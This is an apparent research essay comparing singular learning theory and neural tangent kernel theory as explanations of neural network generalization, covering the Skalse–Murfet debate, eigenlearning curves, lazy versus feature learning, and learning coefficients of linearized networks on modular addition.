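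The bias in the 15-weight learner is weak, though. Suppose the true function is the constant 1, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise has variance 1. About eight more examples then cancel the factor of 17, on average. Skalse says that the same thing happens with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 examples but gives no calculation. A commenter replied that polynomial regression often improves as one adds terms beyond the number of examples, which makes Skalse's claim about the larger case less obvious than he suggests.

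### The replies

Skalse also argued more generally that singular learning theory can't explain generalization. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and he said the theory abstracts away from both. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. Foré is right about λ. For the three-weight learners, λ is 1 or 3/2 for the same target, depending on the map. But a weaker form of Skalse's point holds, because the theorems take λ as an input and don't give its value for a given network.

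Skalse was comparing λ with something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function. Murfet replied that the complexity λ measures is how hard it is, inside a given model, to refine weights that are already almost right. He agreed that one can build a learner in which refinement is easy near x² and hard near the constant, and the three-weight learner is an example. His reply removes an apparent contradiction, but it also gives up the inference from low λ to simple functions that the introductory posts relied on. Levine later stated the theory's version of Occam's razor in these terms, with "simpler" meaning a smaller λ.

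Murfet also corrected the common view that λ measures a region's size. A region's size affects only the bounded part of the free energy. In the polynomial example, the factor of 17 corresponds to a difference of 2.8 in free energy, which comes from the prior probability of coarse regions. A theory that keeps only the leading terms omits this difference, which decides the outcome after one example.

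Dmitry Vaintrob, another researcher who has worked with these methods, agreed with Skalse that the result is relative to the learner's own prior but denied that this makes it trivial. He argued that a prediction relative to the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights) is still a prediction, just as it is informative to know that light follows a locally fastest path, even if that path is not the simplest one. Experiments can test such predictions. On Filan's podcast AXRP in 2024, Murfet suggested using the free-energy trade-off between loss and λ to predict which of two similar solutions the posterior favors, then checking whether gradient descent reaches the same one. It seemed to in a small model that he and his collaborators studied, but he called the general case very unclear.

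The weakness of Vaintrob's reply is that the λ in the theorems is a property of the population loss, and anyone who knows the population loss at every setting of the weights already knows the test loss of every network with that architecture. The prediction therefore assumes that the target suits the learner, which is what Skalse wanted explained. Skalse also overstated his case when he denied that the landscape supports any conclusion about generalization without assumptions about the parameter-function map. The population loss landscape does support such conclusions without those assumptions, for data from the same distribution.

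Vaintrob has since become more critical himself. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post online by October 2025, he wrote that the theory's predictions require an exact singularity, and that a slight mismatch between the architecture and the data can destroy that singularity. In the three-weight learner, for example, λ jumps from 1 to 3/2 if the truth is x² + δ instead of x², however small δ is, although a learner with far fewer than 1/δ² examples could not detect the difference. He still values many of the experiments as measurements of free energy and related quantities from physics, which make sense whether or not a singularity explains them.

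Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the posts that Skalse criticized, called the polynomial example pathological. Carroll expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice, and mentioned a small network in which the posterior put more probability on a solution using one unit than on a solution using two. Another commenter suggested that networks might differ from the polynomials because networks gain extra symmetries at particular functions, while the polynomial learner has the same symmetries everywhere. In a ReLU network with one input, for instance, a crease that lies on a straight stretch of the function can slide along it without changing the function, until it meets the next crease. A function with fewer bends leaves more room for such movement.

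The commenter was right that the polynomial learner is unusual, since its λ never varies. The three-weight learner has the kind of special degeneracy the commenter had in mind, a free direction only where b = 0, yet its λ is still lower for x² than for the constant. So λ tracks simplicity only if the extra freedom occurs at the functions we would call simple. Skalse called his example artificial and said that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. He and Carroll still disagree about whether that correlation follows from the theory. I don't think the theory implies it. The correlation is a claim about networks, and the evidence for it in the exchange was an argument about ReLU creases and one comparison between two small solutions.

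### What the reduction gains

Murfet conceded that the theory does not resolve why networks in particular do well on natural data, and said that Skalse's complaint about the way people presented it was fair. He claimed that the theory makes the problem smaller. If one setting of the weights is drawn at random from the posterior, its expected test loss is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation. This differs from the error of the full Bayesian average by the term ν/n, and it is closer to what practitioners measure. The question of why networks have low test error on natural data then becomes the question of why L₀, λ and ν are low there. Murfet said he did not know much about the answer.

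Explaining generalization by a low learning coefficient λ does more than restate the puzzle, even though λ depends on the unknown target. One value of λ determines the error at every large sample size, so an estimate at n = 100,000 predicts the error at n = 1,000,000, and an experiment could contradict that prediction.

In some models, λ depends only on a broad property of the target. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with the exact values for reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer. For a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, and so 200 weights, their formula gives λ = 40 for every target matrix of rank one and λ = 50 for every target of full rank. Someone who believed that the targets in some field have low rank could therefore predict, before training and without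 knowing the matrix entries, that the network would need fewer examples than for targets of higher rank.

For networks with nonlinear units, the same paper gives exact values or upper bounds for several kinds of three-layer network, and an upper bound on the local coefficient for any real-analytic activation function. The theory still lacks a counterpart of rank, meaning a property of photographs or text that someone can check without already knowing the target and that forces λ to be low in the networks people use. One commenter on Skalse's post suggested a candidate. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four, the spare unit leaves extra free directions, so λ is lower than it would be if the target needed all four units. Skalse replied that this assumes networks already have the right bias for the world. The commenter answered that it assumes something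 about the world, namely that small networks describe it well. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more useful because it names a property of the data that researchers could look for.

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient without knowing the target, but only after training, when they can measure test error directly on held-out examples. A low estimate adds to the explanation only if something else explains why it is low.

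Advocates have since made narrower claims. By the end of the exchange, Murfet saw the theory as useful for studying phase transitions and emerging structure, with a possible return to generalization later. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to determine which solution the posterior favors among alternatives with equal loss. This leaves open whether the favored solution performs well on new data.

### Every account needs an assumption about the data

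Skalse instead argued that the probability that random weights produce a given function falls exponentially with the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and that stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data. Training therefore tends to find simple functions. He added that singular learning theory would also work as an explanation if one assumed that low λ goes with simplicity, but that the λ machinery would then be unnecessary.

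A commenter answered that this explanation also fails to single out neural networks. Suppose a function f occupies a fraction p of the parameter space. Each bit of a description can cut the space in half, so about log₂(1/p) bits, plus a description of the parameter-function map, are enough to specify f. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can't exceed that total, and therefore

p ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant).

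The inequality keeps complicated functions from occupying much of the space, and it holds for any map with a short description, including Skalse's polynomial learner. But it sets only an upper limit, so a simple function may still receive very little probability. Skalse's learner, for example, gives the constant 1 a seventeenth of the probability it gives x⁴. The commenter concluded that one has to explain why networks assign very little probability to fewer useful simple functions than other learners do, and that neither Skalse nor singular learning theory had explained this.

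Even a proven preference for simple functions would help explain generalization only if the functions behind real data are simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the missing argument for this match the explanatory gap. Skalse assumes that the functions behind real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and acknowledges that mathematics cannot establish this. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) finds the same gap in a 2025 paper by Mingard and others, who also look for a simplicity bias in the prior of deep networks and conclude that it would help explain generalization if it matched the simplicity of structured data. *Solomonoff induction* treats identifying the bias as only a starting point.

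The other accounts in this comparison have the same gap, since they too depend on how well the data suit the method. A kernel machine learns quickly when the target consists mostly of functions its kernel favors, and slowly otherwise. In linear regression, gradient descent's bias toward small weights helps if the true weights are small and hurts if they are large in directions the training data don't cover. Scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would remove the local patterns that a convolutional layer uses, while keeping all the information in the image.

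Better mathematics will not close this gap, because logic alone does not connect the examples a learner has seen with those it has not. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from this point and adds that people usually defend an inductive bias by its past successes, which is itself an inductive argument. Its title names a remedy, universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff formulated as a weighting of all computable hypotheses that favors those with shorter programs. *Solomonoff induction* denies that this could complete the explanation. That seems right, because a preference for short programs is also a bias, and it succeeds only if short programs describe the data.

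The need for an assumption about natural data does not count against singular learning theory in particular, but the accounts differ in how much they can predict without one. A kernel theorist can use the architecture and input distribution to compute the order in which a very wide network will learn functions, then check whether real targets come early. In principle, computing the learning coefficient λ for every possible target could give a similar ranking. For the polynomial learner all targets tie, and for the linear network they are ordered by rank. Nobody can yet compute the ranking for the deep nonlinear networks used in practice.

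## Kernel theory: very wide networks as fixed-feature learners

Besides ranking targets, kernel theory predicts a very wide network's test error at each sample size, because training such a network amounts to solving a linear problem. The theory assumes that the network's features don't change during training, which is false for convolutional networks trained in the usual way.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

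Suppose the loss is half the average squared error on the n training examples, and the weights follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then change at the rate dw/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

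Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that move the output at x′ also move the output at x, and it determines how an error on one training example changes the predictions at other inputs. The equation is exact at any width, but Θ depends on the weights, so it can change as training changes them.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change disappears in fully connected networks as the hidden layers widen. A single hidden layer of h units shows why. Let f(x) = (1/√h) Σⱼ vⱼ g(uⱼ·x), where g is the activation function and every weight starts as an independent standard normal draw. Then

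Θ(x, x′) = (1/h) Σⱼ [g(uⱼ·x) g(uⱼ·x′) + vⱼ² g′(uⱼ·x) g′(uⱼ·x′) x·x′].

At initialization the kernel is an average over h independent units, so for large h it is close to its expected value. During training, the factor 1/√h makes the gradient for each weight small, and each weight moves by only about 1/√h. With 10,000 units, a weight of typical size 1 moves by about 0.01. The output still changes by an amount of order one, because it adds up h small changes in the same direction. The kernel is an average over units that have each changed by about 1/√h, so it changes by at most about that much.

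The proof for deeper networks takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative. ReLU doesn't have one, but Jacot and colleagues thought this condition was unnecessary and used ReLU in their experiments. They compared four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000 after 200 training steps. The narrower network's kernel had grown noticeably, while the wider network's kernel had hardly changed.

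### Two kernels, and two ways to be wide

Over random draws of the weights, a wide untrained network's outputs at any two inputs x and x′ are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance Γ(x, x′) is another kernel. In the one-layer case, Γ(x, x′) is the expected value of g(u·x) g(u·x′). This Gaussian-process kernel is the first term of Θ. The second term comes from training the hidden weights, so if only the last layer is trained, the tangent kernel is Γ. Bayesian regression with the untrained network as the prior also uses Γ as its kernel.

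The two kernels can differ a good deal. For ReLU units and inputs of length 1, both equal 1/(2π), about 0.16, when the inputs are perpendicular. When the inputs are identical, Γ is 0.5 and Θ is 1. As a fraction of the value for identical inputs, the similarity of perpendicular inputs is therefore half as large under Θ as under Γ.

If Θ is fixed, the training equation is linear in f, and its solution after long training is

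f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)],

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and f₀ for the network's initial function. The first part is kernel regression, which predicts a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The bracket is left over from the random start. It is zero at the training inputs and averages to zero over initializations.

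Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width. If the output carries a factor 1/h instead of 1/√h, the weights have to move by an amount of order one to fit the labels, and the hidden units come to respond to different aspects of the input. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) describes this "mean-field" limit as a second infinite-width limit, in which the network learns features. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proposed moving between the two regimes at any width by training α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)], where w₀ is the initial weights and α is a chosen number. When α is large, a tiny change in f is enough to fit the labels, so the weights barely move and training is lazy.

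St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to the word "lazy". They show that as width grows, the change in each hidden unit's activation vanishes but the combined size of the changes across the layer does not, and they conclude that the division between lazy and feature learning may be too simple. This finding is still compatible with a fixed kernel. If each of a layer's h units changes by 1/√h, the vector of activations changes by a length of order one, while its own length is of order √h. The relative change therefore still vanishes, and the kernel depends on the relative change because it is an average.

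### Test error from the spectrum

The theory predicts test error by splitting the target into components that the kernel learns at different speeds. The kernel only rescales its eigenfunctions ψᵢ, so averaging Θ(x, x′) ψᵢ(x′) over inputs x′ gives μᵢ ψᵢ(x). The eigenvalues μᵢ, listed from largest to smallest, depend on the architecture and the input distribution but not on the labels. Any target can be written as Σᵢ τᵢ ψᵢ(x), with coefficients τᵢ.

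Training fits the components with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues show that the error on the training data along a component shrinks as e^(−μt), where t is training time and μ is the component's eigenvalue on those data. For 512 MNIST handwritten digits, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to a nearly constant function, and the error along it shrinks about 42 times faster than along the next. Stopping early therefore leaves out the components with small eigenvalues, which often hold more of the noise.

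The same order appears as the training set grows. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the whole learning curve. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, later put it in a simpler form and included noise in the labels. Let σ² be the noise variance and δ ≥ 0 a ridge parameter, which penalizes large solutions and is zero when the learner fits the data exactly. A threshold κ is the one positive solution of

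n = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

Each component then has a learnability qᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ), the average fraction of that component that the learner recovers. The expected squared error on a new noisy label is

E = E₀ [Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)² τᵢ² + σ²], with E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ qᵢ²).

The generalization error is (E − σ²)/(2σ²). As n grows, κ falls, and the learner fits the components whose eigenvalues exceed κ. E₀ is greater than one and measures how strongly the learner overfits noise.

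Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that, with δ = 0, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n. One kernel can therefore learn some functions better than another kernel does only by learning others worse. They checked the sum on ten points around a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target, and found that it was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks. The error formula has no complete proof, because its derivation treats the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables.

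The formula also applies to purely random labels. Every τᵢ is then zero, so the error is E₀σ², which is worse than always predicting zero. The same kernel does well on labels whose large coefficients τᵢ belong to large eigenvalues. The theory therefore covers both memorization and generalization with the same set-up, as the standard of comparison requires.

In the running example, a very wide fully connected linear network has a tangent kernel proportional to x·x′. Each of the 1,024 inputs is then an eigenfunction, and all 1,024 eigenvalues are equal. With n = 100 and δ = 0, every learnability is 100/1,024, or about 0.098. If |c|² is the sum of the nine squared filter weights, the formula gives a generalization error of about

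462 |c|²/σ² + 55,

for a network that starts from the zero function. Always predicting zero gives 512 |c|²/σ². The network has removed about a tenth of the error and added some from fitting noise, and if |c|² = σ², it does slightly worse than predicting zero (517 against 512). Here λ/n gave no usable answer. Above 1,024 examples, the formula gives 524,288/(n − 1,024), almost identical to the exact least-squares result.

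The predicted learning curve depends on the filter only through |c|², so it would be the same for a matrix with no convolutional structure and rows of the same norm. A convolutional architecture leads to a different kernel, with different eigenfunctions.

### A power-law example

Real spectra often fall roughly as a power of the index i. Suppose μᵢ = i^(−b) and τᵢ² = i^(−a), with a and b greater than 1, no noise and no ridge. Replacing the sum for n by an integral gives κ ≈ (C/n)^b, where C is a constant that depends on b. The threshold therefore passes the eigenvalue of a component whose index is proportional to n. Components far beyond that index are almost unlearned, and their total squared coefficient is proportional to n^(−(a−1)). Components well below it contribute errors proportional to κ², which is proportional to n^(−2b). The slower of the two rates dominates:

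E is proportional to n^(−min(a−1, 2b)),

which is the exponent that Bordelon and colleagues derive.

Take a = b = 2, so that the exponent is 1. The learnabilities are:

| Component i | Eigenvalue | Learnability at n = 100 | Learnability at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.290 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.289 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |

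With ten times as much data, the boundary between learned and unlearned components moves ten times further out, and the squared error falls from 0.0244 to 0.00247. A much smoother target, with a = 6, would give an exponent of 4 instead of 5, because the kernel's spectrum then limits the exponent.

If the labels are noisy, a learner that fits them exactly has an extra squared error of about (b − 1)σ², because E₀ approaches b for this family. More data does not remove this error, which is about σ² when b = 2. A ridge prevents it but can slow learning. If the ridge stays fixed as n grows, the exponent for noiseless data eventually drops to min(a − 1, 2b)/b, which is 1/2 in the example.

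Kernel theory, unlike the λ/n law, can accommodate measured learning curves with exponents other than 1. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart list exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for image classification on ImageNet, 0.3 to 0.36 for machine translation and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modeling. Within the power-law family, an exponent of 0.08 would mean a ≈ 1.08, a target spread so thinly over the eigenfunctions that each doubling of the data removes only about 5% of the error. These networks were not kernel machines, so this calculation only restates the measurement in the theory's terms.

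### What the formula needs

Given the kernel, input distribution, target coefficients, noise variance and ridge, the formula gives the whole learning curve at finite n without a training run. Bordelon and colleagues found that it agreed very closely with the results of trained networks, including a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units and 30 inputs. The predicted curve also matched on real data, in a test with 8,000 MNIST images and a three-layer network.

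However, the MNIST prediction used the labels of all 8,000 images, including those held out for testing, to compute the target coefficients. Other researchers therefore call such a formula an "omniscient" risk estimator. The formula explains a learning curve, but anyone with the test labels could also measure the error directly.

If the ridge is positive, the theory links test error to training error by E = (nκ/δ)² × (training error). Since κ does not depend on the target, a user can estimate test error from a fit to the training data alone, without knowing the target coefficients.

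The predicted curve has no dependence on the optimizer's path, as long as training stays lazy and runs to the end.

### Lazy training against feature learning

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) compared the performance of lazy training and feature learning. Its main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes, with the ten classes merged into two. The networks were trained on 10,000 images and tested on 50,000. The experiments varied the output scale α over 11 orders of magnitude and averaged results over 10 to 20 random initializations. For large α, the test error settled at that of a kernel frozen at initialization. The boundary between the regimes scaled as 1/√h, where h is the network's width, so a wider network needs a smaller α before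 its features begin to change.

Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks generally had lower test error in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10 with the Adam optimizer had lower error when they learned features. Chizat and Bach had found feature learning better for both a convolutional network on CIFAR10 and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. But they trained the fully connected network on labels produced by another small network, whereas Geiger and colleagues used real images. The advantage of feature learning depends on the data as well as the architecture.

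Test error fell with width in both the fixed-kernel and feature-learning regimes, so the benefit of width is not evidence of a fixed kernel. Geiger and colleagues attribute the improvement to random variation between initializations, which shrinks as 1/√h, where h is the width. Averaging the outputs of several moderately wide networks gave a similar improvement.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, at α = 1 and α = 100 on CIFAR10 with 15% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The tangent kernel rotated steadily at α = 1, the feature-learning regime, and stayed almost the same at α = 100, the lazy regime. The feature-learning network fitted most of the correctly labeled images before it began to memorize the wrong labels. The lazy network soon learned both kinds together, and its best test loss was higher. Both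 runs started from the same weights, so the difference comes from the regime. The result covers only one kind of task, and wrong labels may favor a learner that fits easy examples first.

A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. St-Arnaud and colleagues summarize experiments by Jaehoon Lee and others in 2020, in which tangent kernels often outperformed finite-width fully connected networks but usually did worse than conventional convolutional ones. So the fixed kernel describes fully connected networks on images well, but it is less accurate for the networks people use for images. The lazy theory therefore can't be trusted to reproduce the 33-point gap between Inception and the fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

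A fixed kernel can perform poorly on a target that depends on only one direction of the input. Let the inputs be uniform on a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, and let the target be (u·x)² minus its average, for an unknown vector u. The kernel of a wide fully connected network doesn't change when both inputs rotate together, so every function of this quadratic type has the same learnability. There are 524,799 independent functions of this type, and their learnabilities can't add up to more than n, so with n = 20,000 each is at most 0.038. If a target has learnability q, the squared error is at least (1 − q)² of its variance, so the kernel learner leaves at least 92% of the variance unexplained.

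The target has only 1,024 unknowns. A Bayesian learner whose model is the single unit (w·x)² has a learning coefficient of 512 and, with noise variance σ², a squared error of about 0.05σ² at the same n. This comparison favors the single unit, whose form matches the target exactly, but it also shows the limitation of a fixed kernel. The kernel's features point in all directions because the initial weights do, and 20,000 examples are too few to pick out one direction by reweighting those features. A network whose hidden weights turn toward u during training could do much better, if gradient descent finds that direction.

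### Kernels that change during training

A change in the kernel during training does not always improve generalization. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes kernel rescaling, in which only the overall size of the kernel changes, from kernel adaptation, in which training changes its direction in a way that depends on the data. In the eigenlearning formula with no ridge, multiplying every eigenvalue by the same factor multiplies κ by that factor and leaves every learnability unchanged. If the kernel growth that Jacot and colleagues saw in their narrower network were uniform, it would only speed up training. Adaptation, by contrast, can change the eigenfunctions and so move the target into components with larger eigenvalues. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees* also reports experiments in which networks with fixed random features fell short of the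 best learning curves that feature-learning networks reached for a given amount of computation.

Attempts to extend the learning-curve formula usually keep part of the fixed-kernel assumption. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) models transformers with a kernel that drifts slowly during training. Its theorem uses the average kernel over the run and assumes that the eigenvalue decay rate stays stable. The paper predicts that error would fall faster with more data if training steepened this decay, but the theorem does not show that training does so. The theorem's setting also ties the target's coefficients to the eigenvalues, so a steeper decay in one means a steeper decay in the other. In the power-law example, where a and b are separate, a steeper spectrum alone improves the exponent only when 2b is below a − 1. Otherwise, the exponent improves only if the target's coefficients fall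 faster in the new eigenfunctions.

*A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) reviews earlier work on how the components evolve and concludes that no single law covers them, because the dynamics depend on architecture, weight scaling and training settings. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) lists what a full theory would need: an equation for the kernel's evolution that holds throughout training, a description of the functions that the final kernel can represent, and error bounds for regression with a kernel that changes over time.

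*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on the first of these for networks that start from very small weights. Let wⱼ be the vector of all the weights of hidden unit j. For a smooth activation function, the output is approximately f(0) + Σⱼ wⱼᵀA(x)wⱼ, where the architecture determines the matrix A(x). Training this model depends on the weights only through the matrix M = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, regardless of the number of units. When the matrices that describe the data share their eigenvectors, each component of M grows in proportion to its current size until it saturates. A component can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise abruptly, whereas under a fixed kernel the error along each component decays exponentially from the start. When many such rises overlap, the loss follows a power law in training time. Ziyin and colleagues leave aside how the loss depends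 on the number of examples, so their result does not replace the formula for E.

The fixed-kernel formula assumes that the kernel does not depend on the training labels. A tangent kernel that has adapted to the task during training violates this assumption, so measuring its eigenvalues and putting them into the formula is not a sound shortcut. This calculation would also need a finished training run, so it would not have the kernel account's main advantage over an estimated learning coefficient.

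## What singular learning theory says about the kernel limit

A network in the lazy regime is linear in its parameters, so its learning coefficient is exactly half the number of its independent features. The coefficient predicts test error well when that number is small compared with the training set, but badly for the very wide networks that kernel theory describes.

### The coefficient of a linearized network

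Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, prove the result. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its d parameters, evaluated at the starting weights w₀. The linearized network is

f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + φ(x)·(w − w₀).

Suppose that some setting w\* reproduces the target. At any other w, the prediction is off by φ(x)·(w − w\*). With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the excess loss is therefore

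K(w) = ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ A (w − w\*), with A = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ]/σ².

The matrix A is a weighted covariance of the features. For other losses, the weight 1/σ² becomes the expected second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, and the formula holds only near w\*.

Let r be the rank of A, which is the number of its positive eigenvalues. In coordinates that line up with the eigenvectors, K(w) is a weighted sum of r squares, and the other d − r coordinates have no effect on it. As in a regular model, but with r directions instead of d, the volume where K(w) < ε is proportional to ε^(r/2), so

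λ = r/2, with multiplicity m = 1.

For a network with one output, E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] and the tangent kernel have the same positive eigenvalues, so the rank r is the number of eigenfunctions that the kernel can learn. In the running example, the kernel has 1,024 eigenfunctions for each of 1,024 outputs, which gives r = 1,048,576 and λ = 524,288.

### Linearizing at the solution or at the start

When the target is realizable and the loss is the negative log-probability, A equals the Hessian of the population loss at w\*. Muta and Imaizumi proved that this Hessian's rank is at most 2λ, so linearizing a network at its own solution cannot raise the learning coefficient.

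The model y = w₁w₂x + noise, with a true output of zero, has excess loss proportional to w₁²w₂². Its gradient is (w₂x, w₁x), which vanishes at the origin, so the model linearized there can't change its output. This gives r = 0 and a coefficient of 0, while the true coefficient is 1/2. At the solution w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, the gradient is (0, x), so r = 1 and both coefficients are 1/2. Linearization loses information only where the loss rises more slowly than quadratically.

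Kernel theory instead linearizes at the random initial weights, where the coefficient can be higher than the true one. The linear network y = u(v·x), with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, shows both effects when the true output is zero. Around random weights u₀ and v₀, the linearized network can change its 2 × 2 matrix in three independent directions, and one combination of these changes makes the output zero.

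| Model, for a true output of zero | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| Linearized at the solution u = v = 0 | 0 |
| Full network | 1 |
| Linearized at random initial weights | 3/2 |

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks*, found a much larger difference in a network with one layer of tanh units. The target is again zero, with noise of variance 1, and every weight has a standard normal prior. If the first-layer weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are learned, a network with h hidden units and N outputs has λ = hN/2. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, λ is 500,000. Learning the first layer too doubles the number of learned weights from one million to two million, but λ is then at most 13,737. With one input, one output and the same 10,000 hidden units, λ is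 exactly 5,000 when the first layer is fixed and 50 when it is learned.

The zero target favors the full network as strongly as possible, because it makes every hidden unit redundant. Watanabe also proves that, for any target and any n, the average free energy over random frozen first layers is at least as high as the free energy of a learner that averages over the first layer. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of minus a logarithm is at least minus the logarithm of the average. Generalization errors are ordered the same way only if the gap in free energy does not shrink as n grows, which Watanabe does not prove for general targets.

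His frozen network also has the Gaussian-process kernel Γ, not the tangent kernel, whose additional features could double r in the large example.

### What happens as width grows

Watanabe's value hN/2 describes the error only once the data have pinned down every feature. His exact expression for the frozen network's error involves the eigenvalues νᵢ of the h × h covariance of the hidden units. If n is large compared with the number of features learned so far, the expression reduces to

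generalization error ≈ (N/2n) Σᵢ qᵢ², with qᵢ = nνᵢ/(nνᵢ + 1).

This keeps a term that Watanabe drops as n goes to infinity. The qᵢ are the learnabilities from kernel theory, for a ridge of 1 and a threshold κ of about 1/n. When nνᵢ is much larger than 1 for every i, each qᵢ is close to 1 and the error is hN/2n, which equals λ/n. A feature with nνᵢ far below 1 adds almost nothing to the error but still adds 1/2 per output to λ.

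The difference is large even in a simple case. Take one output, a zero target, noise of variance 1 and eigenvalues νᵢ = 1/i² for i up to r. With n = 10,000 examples, the two formulas give:

| Rank r | λ/n | Spectral formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0039 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0039 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.0039 |

Once the rank r exceeds a few hundred, adding features no longer affects the error, but λ/n keeps growing. The learner's error before it sees any data is below 0.49, and λ/n exceeds this at r = 10,000.

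The two accounts agree when r is finite, n is well above r, and n times the smallest positive eigenvalue is well above the ridge. Without a ridge, the first two conditions are enough. The sample size needed to meet these conditions depends on how many inputs the network has. With 100 inputs, random tanh units overlap little and their covariance probably has no tiny eigenvalues, so Watanabe's 500,000/n should hold once n is well above 10,000. With one input, the units are smooth functions of a single number, so most eigenvalues are far below 1/n at any practical sample size.

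If r is infinite, no learning coefficient exists. In the example, the error then falls as (π/8)/√n, so multiplying the measured error by n to estimate λ would give about 39 at n = 10,000 and 393 at n = 1,000,000. The sum of the qᵢ is a better measure of complexity at a given n. Muta and Imaizumi describe a sum of the same form, MacKay's effective dimension, and note that the Hessian's rank is an upper bound on it.

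The free energy has the same problem. At r = 10,000 and n = 10,000, the term λ log n is about 46,000, but the free energy exceeds its unavoidable part nS by only about 76. The term that the asymptotic formula treats as bounded has to cancel almost all of λ log n, so the formula's leading terms give no useful estimate at this sample size.

All of this concerns lazy training. The formula λ = r/2 does not apply to the infinite-width limit in which networks learn features, because the features change during training.

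### Quadratic networks on modular addition

Cullen and colleagues used the coefficient of a network with frozen features to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts badly on new data for a long time before abruptly improving. The task is to compute a + b modulo a prime p. The input is a list of 2p entries in which ones mark the two numbers, and the output is a list of p entries that marks the answer. Each of the h hidden units squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

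One explanation of grokking is that the network moves from a memorizing solution with a high learning coefficient to a generalizing solution with a lower one. The calculation for the memorizing solution assumes that the first layer has barely moved and that only the output weights fit the data. The learning coefficient is then p/2 times the rank of the hidden features, and it lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½ph. The calculation for the generalizing solution counts the independent ways in which changes to all the weights can change the function. Each of the h hidden units has 3p weights and one rescaling that leaves its function unchanged, so the coefficient is ½h(3p − 1) for a generic solution.

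With p = 53 and h = 1,024, as in the main experiment, the memorizing formula gives between about 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalizing formula gives 80,896. The generalizing solution therefore has the higher value, whereas the explanation needs it to have the lower one.

The exact value is the upper end of the memorizing range. Each of the 53² = 2,809 possible inputs involves a different product of first-layer weights, so the features of 1,024 random units are linearly independent and have rank 1,024.

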